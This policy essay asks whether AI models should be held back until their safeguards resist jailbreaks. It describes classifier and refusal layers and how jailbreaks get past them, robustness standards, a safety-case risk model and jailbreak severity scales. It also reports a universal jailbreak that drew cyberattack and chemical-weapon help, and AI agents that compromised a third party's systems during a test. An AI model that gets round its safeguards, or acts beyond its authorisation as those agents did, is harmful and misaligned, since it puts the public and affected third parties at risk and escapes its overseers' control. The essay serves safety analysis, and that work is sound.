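# Should AI Models Be Held Back Until They Resist Jailbreaks?

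## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the decision to release a model

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its developer's safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the safeguards would have blocked only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks only a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours, and developers fear it most because whoever has one doesn't need to find a new jailbreak for each question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from earlier Anthropic research, which counts a technique as universal if it consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions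 in one domain.

No developer claims to have stopped jailbreaks altogether, and Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. A company that releases a capable model therefore knows that somebody will get around the safeguards to some degree. The dispute is over whether the company should delay release until getting around them is much harder.

### The ability stays in the model

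A language model gets its abilities from training on a large body of text and from later practice on tasks. In refusal training, the developer then teaches it to decline certain requests by giving it examples of refusals and rewarding it when it declines. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledged in a June 2025 report that current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities.

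Safeguards can withhold much of what a model is able to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with its ordinary safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a given software flaw. It completed 92% with the permissions that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders under a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic released one underlying model as both Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for a small group of trusted partners.

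Removing the ability would be safer, and developers have tried to do so by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or making a finished model "unlearn" it. But the knowledge of pathogens that could help a weapon-maker also helps people who develop vaccines, and a model can sometimes piece together a dangerous answer from harmless parts. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a little further training on a small dataset may restore an unlearned ability. So developers mostly leave the ability in place and add safeguards against its misuse.

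Jailbreaks matter more as models improve, because a jailbreak can't get more out of a model than the model is able to do. A model that could only repeat an encyclopedia would give an attacker little. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 pointed to significant uplift, meaning help beyond what an attacker could already get elsewhere, for someone developing a biological weapon, so the flaw in its safeguard mattered far more than it would have in a weaker model.

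Jailbreaks don't give attackers all of a model's ability, though. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a hard science exam under two jailbreaks, its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They were only partly reassured, since the gap between the two suggests that attackers can find jailbreaks that lower performance less.

### The layers a request meets

Before a user sends a prompt, the developer can verify their identity, block certain places or organisations, and reserve the most sensitive abilities for vetted customers. These checks miss impostors and trusted users who misuse their access. OpenAI's list of threats includes both compromised accounts and use outside an approved scope. The checks are also limited in what they can establish; in June 2026, for example, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time.

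An input classifier, a separate AI system, then checks the request and blocks it if it seems dangerous. Classifiers have to use little compute because they process every request. OpenAI uses two tiers, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model decides whether the content is prohibited. In a similar design at Anthropic, about a tenth of traffic went on to the slower stage. Input classifiers block some harmless requests (false positives) and miss some harmful ones whose purpose isn't clear from the text they receive (false negatives). Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary so that some probably harmless requests are blocked, and calls this range of requests the safety margin.

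A request that gets through reaches the model, which may refuse it because of its training. Refusal training is useful because it draws on the model's understanding of the request. It fails when someone puts a request in a form unlike those the model learned to decline. Developers can train the model on each new failure they find, but the model may then also refuse ordinary medical questions.

If the model does answer, an output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The classifier can miss an answer that looks harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers could exploit the separation between input and output classifiers, and replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the question and answer together. Testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt, though the new classifier cost about 50%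 more to run. Later versions cost much less, partly because they read the model's internal activity, which the computer has already calculated in producing the answer.

When a biology request is blocked on Fable 5, the user still gets an answer from a less capable Claude model. Users can turn this switching off. According to Anthropic's support pages, the conversation then pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

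The last layer works after the fact and looks for misuse that shows only across many exchanges. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for each account, so that staff can spot, for instance, an automated influence campaign. Warnings and bans follow, but by then the user may have the answer, and someone who spreads the work over several accounts leaves less of a pattern in each. Review also requires the company to keep records of what people typed, which many users would rather it did not do.

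### Why developers stack imperfect layers

Security engineers call using several layers of safeguards defence in depth. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, a briefing from the US policy group ARI, gives an example in which five layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently of one another. The probability that an attack gets through all five is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

That calculation assumes the layers fail independently. If all five had the same blind spots, one attack in ten would get through, the same as with a single layer. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and nobody outside the companies can say exactly where. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. Even if only one attack in 100,000 got through, that would be poor protection against an attacker who can automate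 the attempts, unless the company detects the failed attempts and closes the account.

A second argument for layered safeguards depends on what the attacker needs. OpenAI hypothesises that a would-be biological weapon-maker needs repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it is less worried about one answer slipping past one layer. Each step is another chance to refuse, block or ban. This seems plausible for biology, but it is probably less reassuring for cyberattacks, where a single working exploit can do a lot of damage.

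### Misuse, and a model acting on its own

Jailbreaks are a form of misuse, in which a person who wants something harmful gets the model to help. A model can also cause harm that no user asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats misuse and unauthorised action by a model as separate pathways to severe cyber harm. Its example of unauthorised action is the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems.

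A robustness requirement bars a developer from training a model further, using it or releasing it until its safeguards resist jailbreaks to a stated standard. It is aimed at misuse, which is a different problem from a model exceeding its instructions. The same monitoring systems can watch for both, but evidence about one tells us little about the other, since a model that never exceeds its instructions might still obey a malicious user.

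### Biology, chemistry and cyberattack

The debate is mostly about biological and chemical weapons and about attacks on computer systems. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack of either kind as a credible concern.

Both domains are dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves good and bad ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

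Cyber requests are harder still to sort. A company that hires testers to break into its own network is paying them to do what a burglar would do, with the same tools and in the same order. Anthropic, in a July 2026 post, divides cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
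| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a network by breaking in | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Requests in the second row are hard to classify because the legitimate ones differ from the criminal ones in who is doing the work and who authorised it, and a classifier that reads only the text can't check either. The same answer can also move from one category to another within a few years, since finding a flaw is dangerous in the wrong hands when no other available model can find it, but routine maintenance once every scanner detects it.

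Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked, which frustrated biologists but left the model usable for most other people. In August 2026 it narrowed the block so that about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model, though it still blocked professional research in areas such as virology and toxicology. A similarly broad block on cybersecurity would hinder the people who repair software and, to some extent, ordinary programmers. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cyber classifier in June, the new version flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

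### Hosted models, open weights and capability thresholds

Everything so far assumes a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls or supervises and takes users' requests over the internet. The developer can monitor the traffic and, when someone discovers a jailbreak, change the classifier for all users at once.

The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Account checks, classifiers and bans then apply only if the person running the copy chooses to install them. The effects of refusal training remain in the weights, but the Frontier Model Forum reports research in which training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens, was enough to undo them. Someone who can retrain a model has little need of a jailbreak. The developer also cannot recall the copies.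 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. The important test for an open-weight model is therefore whether it still lacks the dangerous ability after someone has tried to train it back in, and a test of resistance to jailbreaks measures the wrong thing, or at least not enough.

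A robustness requirement also needs a way to identify the models it should cover. Most developers' policies use a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) defines such thresholds as abilities that could enable extreme harm if the developer deployed the model without additional safeguards. Usually, the developer first tests what the model can do. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer then adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

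OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is a concrete case. A model meets it in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working exploits, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, when given only a high-level goal.

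Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and then judged them sufficient. Reaching the threshold meant that Astra needed more protection, but how much was enough was left to OpenAI's judgment.

A developer can also release a model with limits, either by opening it to a few vetted organisations first or by releasing it widely with whole subjects blocked. Anthropic says it blocked biology in Fable 5 because waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

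### An old problem in a new kind of model

Researchers found a version of this problem in image classifiers long before chatbots. A classifier learns an approximate statistical boundary between, say, cats and dogs. Researchers have known for more than a decade that someone can alter a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier puts it on the wrong side of that boundary. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. In one well-known demonstration, a few carefully designed stickers on a stop sign kept a driving system from recognising it.

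The obvious remedy is adversarial training, in which developers generate deceptive inputs and train the model to handle them. It helps, but no training set contains every possible manipulation. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field who now works at Anthropic, summed up its record as "over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere" (quoted by ARI).

Language models have the same weakness. They also work by classification, choosing the next fragment of text from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, and their learned boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse is as approximate as an image classifier's boundary between cats and dogs. Increasing model size has helped unevenly, despite hopes that it would fix this weakness as it had fixed other stubborn problems. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) reported tests on models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion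 parameters. Across that range, attackers' success rate on spam detection fell from around 90% to 10%, but on some other tasks size made little difference. Adversarial training worked much better, but the defender had to use orders of magnitude more computing power than the attacker.

Those models were small, and the attacks were of one narrow type. Developers have since put far more effort into defence, with very uneven results. When the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke the safeguards of two for under $300 each, while those of the other two held.

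## What "robust enough" could mean

FAR.AI couldn't break two of the four models it tested, but that doesn't settle whether those two were robust enough to release. A robustness requirement has to specify what the developer holds back, what standard the safeguards must meet, what evidence counts, and who judges it. People who agree that models should be "robust before release" may disagree about all four.

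### What the developer holds back

A rule could stop further training, use inside the company, general release, or access to a single capability.

Halting training is the most drastic of these, and jailbreak tests are an awkward condition for it. Outsiders can't send prompts to a model that is still in training, and the developer can't test the safeguards of a model it hasn't built. Someone who wants training halted needs another reason, such as a fear that thieves will copy the weights, or that a company will release the model whatever the tests show because it has already spent the money. A milder rule would require developers to justify their plans before training. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety engineering critique, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a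 crash are only part of the case for their safety. For AI, they suggest that those decisions could include changing training methods to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

A rule about release would not cover a developer's internal use of a model. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed two successors to Mythos 5 in August 2026, and that its staff were already using the stronger one heavily to write software and automate engineering. Employees are fewer than the public and easier to trace, so jailbreaks are probably a smaller worry there than a model acting on its own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly covers its review before internal deployment under misalignment, meaning a model with aims its developer didn't intend.

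Withholding only one capability takes the least away from users. People who would reject a strict standard for the whole model might accept one for its most dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws that other models miss. But a broad block is easier to protect against jailbreaks than a narrow one, because it is simpler for a classifier to stop nearly all biology than to pick out the dangerous part.

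The right answer can therefore depend on the restriction being considered and the threat it is meant to address. Suppose a skilled tester needs ten hours to get past a model's biology safeguards. That might justify reserving virology for vetted laboratories without justifying a halt to training a model that most customers use for programming. If the main fear is theft of the weights, blocking virology for customers doesn't help, because the thief can run the model without the classifiers, whereas stopping training would at least leave less to steal.

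### Four standards

The easiest standard to state is **no jailbreak at all**. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that every system his team had tested was vulnerable, though the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). Both the 10-minute and the 7-hour models would fail this standard, so a developer would get no credit for a forty-fold improvement. The standard would also hold back a model over a jailbreak that unlocked only harmless answers.

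A model could count as robust enough if **testers find no universal jailbreak after a stated effort**. This standard excludes trivial cases, but developers need to define "universal" carefully. Anthropic counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on most questions in a domain. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the technique must work automatically and get answers as good as those from a model with no safeguards.

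The stated effort matters at least as much, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows why. It was one of the two models that held in FAR.AI's tests. Five days after FAR.AI published that result, its chief executive, Adam Gleave, co-wrote an article saying that a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from the same model (Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). There is no contradiction here. One set of testers with one budget found nothing, and somebody else found something. A rule that doesn't fix the testers' skill, time, tools and access would let a developer pass by hiring weak testers. (FAR.AI's own Minimal Standard takes another route and lists defences that developers should have in place.)

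This standard also misses narrow jailbreaks that do great harm. A jailbreak that works on only one task would not count against a model, even if the task was finding an unknown flaw in software that half the world's servers run.

**A safeguard could be robust enough if breaking it costs more than the feared attackers can pay.** The developer first has to say who those attackers are. Clymer and colleagues consider a "novice actor" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. If a safeguard can be broken for $300, breaking it would have to cost about a hundred times as much to stop that person. A government could pay far more, but it also has its own experts and may gain less from the model.

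However, only the first attacker has to pay the full cost of discovering a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. Such a group can pay for a technique once and teach it to all its members, and if someone posts the technique online, others can get it for almost nothing. A developer using this standard therefore has to track what a working jailbreak costs to obtain as well as what it costs to discover. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper even buys jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them.

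**Remaining risk below a limit.** Under the last standard, the developer estimates how much harm the model will add with its safeguards in place and argues that the total is acceptable. It does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators introduced safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them. A weak safeguard could meet this standard if few people are able and willing to exploit it, and even a very good one could fail if a single successful jailbreak would be catastrophic.

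### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

The paper by Clymer and colleagues is useful because it works through the fourth standard from start to finish. Clymer and colleagues, from Redwood Research, the training programme MATS, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute, imagine a developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer must show that the risk added by the safeguarded model doesn't exceed a threshold, T, such as a number of expected deaths a year.

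First, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. A red team, people who attack the system with the developer's permission, then tries to get the model to answer each request. The developer grades the answers from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unprotected model's) and records how long each tester spends. The result is a curve for each tester, showing how many requests that person got the model to answer after a given number of hours.

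The developer has to handle account bans separately, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks. It leaves the testers' accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their time. A second team estimates the right penalty by trying to get round the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them to estimate E(r), the total time an attacker would spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

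The next step turns time into risk. The annual risk in any scenario is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. Without safeguards, a novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes longer:

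p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

So in this risk model, safeguards only delay attackers, which reduces risk because some give up before they get far enough. To calculate the uplift, the developer takes R for a world with the safeguarded AI model and subtracts R for a world without it.

As an invented example, suppose that 100 people make an attempt each year, that the project takes 300 requests at 10 a day, and that anyone who completes them has a 5% chance of success. With an unprotected model, this takes 30 days. If 40 of the 100 people last that long, there are 2 successes a year. Now suppose the red team's results imply that evading safeguards adds 60 days. If only 5 people last the full 90 days, successes fall to 0.25 a year. If 0.1 a year would have happened without any model, the model adds 0.15 a year, or one extra success every six or seven years. But if 10 people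 last 90 days, the model adds 0.4 a year, nearly three times as many. Nobody has good data on how long would-be mass murderers would persist, so this part of the estimate is a guess.

Passing once before launch isn't enough, since far more people attack a model after release. The imaginary developer keeps the red team working, lets it search the internet for new techniques, and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to cross the threshold. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made every safeguard useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to carry out a project even with an unprotected model helping them.

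The finished safety case joins three claims:

- The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along the path that the developer studied.
- The evaluations overstate the danger if they err at all, and the developer will respond in time.
- The safeguards will stay in place.

The authors call the uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. One cautious assumption, that a model with broken safeguards is as capable as an unprotected one, looks more justified now than it might have in 2025. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* tested 28 jailbreaks on a range of Claude models and found that the loss in capability shrinks as models become more capable, and that the most advanced jailbreaks cause almost none. A developer therefore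 shouldn't discount the risk on the basis of Claude Opus 4's lower exam scores under jailbreaks.

This standard is hard to apply to fast harms such as cyberattacks, because a promise to respond within a month is useless against them. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. Their method also works poorly when there are many routes to harm, because the experts can't write a set of requests that represents them all.

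Feakins and colleagues raise a more general objection from safety engineering, which is that AI researchers tend to write safety cases around the decision to deploy, after the developer has made its main design choices. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the company was going to do anyway. Continuous testing and a duty to restrict access partly address this objection, provided that the company actually restricts access when its own estimate indicates that it should.

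### What a clean test shows

All four standards depend on testing, and it is easy to overrate a test in which every jailbreak fails. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the probability of 1,000 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 0.3%.

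If an attacker also gets 1,000 tries, a success rate of 0.3% gives them about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The true rate may be much lower, but the clean test can't rule out a rate at which this attacker would almost always succeed. To show with the same confidence that the attacker has no more than a 5% chance, the testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success.

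Measured rates for some current models are higher than 0.3%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one break after roughly 210 tries on Astra and 50 on Gemini. An attacker would need much more than one break to make a weapon, and these figures leave out account bans, which may end the attack well before the fiftieth try.

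In practice, however, attempts aren't independent. An attacker learns from each refusal, dropping what didn't work and building on what nearly did, so the hundredth try may have a much better chance than the first. Once a technique works, the attacker can reuse it and share it. Testers' attempts may not be independent either. A thousand small variations on one known technique may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide much less evidence of robustness than a thousand independent tests would. Dependence can occasionally help the defender, as when many novices copy the same technique from a forum after it has stopped working, but a developer can't assume that dangerous attackers will do the same.

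This is a good reason to measure hours of skilled effort instead of counting prompts. The red team in Clymer and colleagues' example can adapt as an attacker would, and earns large sums when it succeeds. Apart from routine patching, the developer avoids training the safeguards on the team's attacks, because safeguards tuned to a handful of testers would look stronger than they are.

### Grading the jailbreaks that testers find

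If testers do find a jailbreak, somebody has to decide whether it is bad enough to hold back the model. Developers and governments had no common scale for this when the US government's export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026. In early July Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only cybersecurity and grades a jailbreak on four axes:

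| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers well beyond the tools they already have, and speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with language models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

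The graders add up the scores and convert the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, graders can raise the calculated level, for instance when a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many tasks would be CJS-4, while one that produces a textbook attack on a database would be CJS-0.

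Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model then and used it to find the flaw, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored as severe. The same jailbreak used to find the same flaw today would score zero, because every scanner now detects it.

This is sensible if the aim is to measure marginal risk, the risk that one model adds given the models and tools already available. But it would cause problems for a rule that barred release while anyone knew of a jailbreak at CJS-3 or above. A developer could come to meet the rule without improving its safeguards, because a competitor had released an equally capable model with weaker ones. A model that met the rule could also suddenly stop meeting it, because a jailbreak that a trusted researcher has kept secret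 scores zero for discoverability, and its level may jump on the day somebody posts it.

Experience in software security suggests that relying too heavily on such scores is risky. Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that CVSS ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed, and that the US cybersecurity agency has stopped using it to set repair deadlines. Jailbreak scores may have a similar gap, because the same technique could be a nuisance in a customer-service chatbot but a disaster in a model that controls a company's servers.

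Still, a common scale with known faults seems better than none, and the idea has spread. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, which also covers capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

### Who judges

The Forum's members make the models that its scale would grade, and developers now do most of the judging themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers' rubrics for grading jailbreaks are often secret and differ between companies. They also say developers have a reason to understate what they find, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and in Gleave's experience the developers listen but dispute how severe the findings are and decide for themselves when to make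 fixes.

Self-grading also affects what evidence exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. A company may have few reported jailbreaks only because people have no good way to report them.

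A safety case doesn't remove the problem. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the only evidence for several key claims is "expert assessment", including that the test requests are representative and that the model's parameters are cautious. Clymer and colleagues say that red-team members shouldn't own shares in the developer, because this might weaken their incentive to break the safeguards. The same worry surely applies to whoever picks the experts and sets T.

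Developers do have an advantage in judging robustness. They can run the model with its safeguards off, inspect the classifiers and see how people are using it, and an outside examiner without that access would be guessing. But an examiner could be given access, as bank inspectors are. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, calls for placing independent examiners inside the companies and having government agencies set hazard levels, each with required safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a smaller change, an independent clearinghouse that would collect jailbreak reports, grade them by one rubric and coordinate the fixes. They model it on a centre that has handled software flaws this way since 1988.

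Outside judges would need a published standard to apply, and there isn't much of one yet. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Governments can be just as opaque. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities in the summer of 2026 but chose not to release the text.

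## The case for making release depend on robustness

To justify a robustness requirement, it isn't enough to show that jailbreaks are harmful. Supporters also have to explain why a developer should wait for better safeguards, when it could release the model and repair the safeguards as people break them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some models can now give help that could lead to a catastrophe.
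2. A jailbreak gives an attacker nearly all of that help.
3. If the harm can't be undone, repairing the safeguards after release is too late.
4. Developers build better safeguards when they can't release a model without them.

AI safety researchers had made a version of this case by 2023, mostly to argue for more research on robustness. They assumed that attackers would have access to hosted models and that those models would be more dangerous than open-weight ones. The claim about catastrophe was still a forecast. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned the US Congress that year that within two to three years models might be able to supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon. That period has passed, so the forecast can now be checked.

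### Hacking a company network

The evidence of dangerous ability is strongest for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated company network that testers use to practise attacks. In earlier ranges the institute had left a weak path for models to find, but it planted none in this one. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the range took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's two newest models solved it in every run they completed:

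| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute reported that in April the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had got all the way through a small, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

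The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. At a real company, somebody might notice an intruder who stays for 15 hours. The perfect score may also overstate the model's reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

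Switching off the safeguards was reasonable, since the argument is about what attackers could do after getting past them. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, but at $168 an attempt, an attacker can afford to fail against most companies and move on to the next.

Tests on real software and hardware gave a more modest result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

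Breaking into one company isn't a catastrophe, but using the same ability on a power grid, or on hundreds of companies at once, could be. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is meant to identify models that could break into many well-defended systems, and the institute said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. Defenders can use these models to find flaws too, but finding a flaw doesn't protect a company until it installs the fix. The first premise now looks true for hacking, though there is some doubt about how well the models would do against defenders who are actively fighting back.

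### Making a biological weapon

The evidence that AI helps novices with biology is mixed, and the most realistic study found the least benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience the use of an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025. Together, the tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

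The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that AI helped somewhat. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

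AI made a much bigger difference to work people could do on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

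In a third study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested one of Amazon's models before release. They asked 527 people, most with a little training in a relevant science, to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts graded the plans without knowing which people had used AI. Using AI made a material difference only to the radiological plans, and it had the least effect on the biological ones.

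Gupta and colleagues set a high bar for material uplift, however. An improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. A real but smaller benefit would have counted as no material uplift.

Sceptics can fairly say that these results don't show an amateur using a chatbot to make a weapon. Besides knowing what to do, laboratory work involves keeping cells alive, noticing contamination and repeating a procedure until it works. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial didn't even have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

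The best reply is that the studies may have tested the wrong models and people. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used models from 2025, and newer trials are small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how much a new model, Beam, and the existing Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, but the result wasn't statistically significant. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts may gain too, since GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, which lets an expert try far more designs.

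If people who already have some training gain the most, a safety case that covers only novices leaves out the attackers who matter most. There are fewer trained attackers, but each is more likely to succeed.

Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a human-caused outbreak would become twice as likely if a future repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The original trial suggests that models from mid-2025 are unlikely to have an effect that large.

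For biology, the first premise is plausible but unproven. Supporters of a requirement don't think they need proof, since the clearest proof would be an outbreak. They would apply the rule to any model whose developer can't rule out serious uplift. That is a defensible way to treat a small chance of enormous harm, but it means the argument rests partly on caution.

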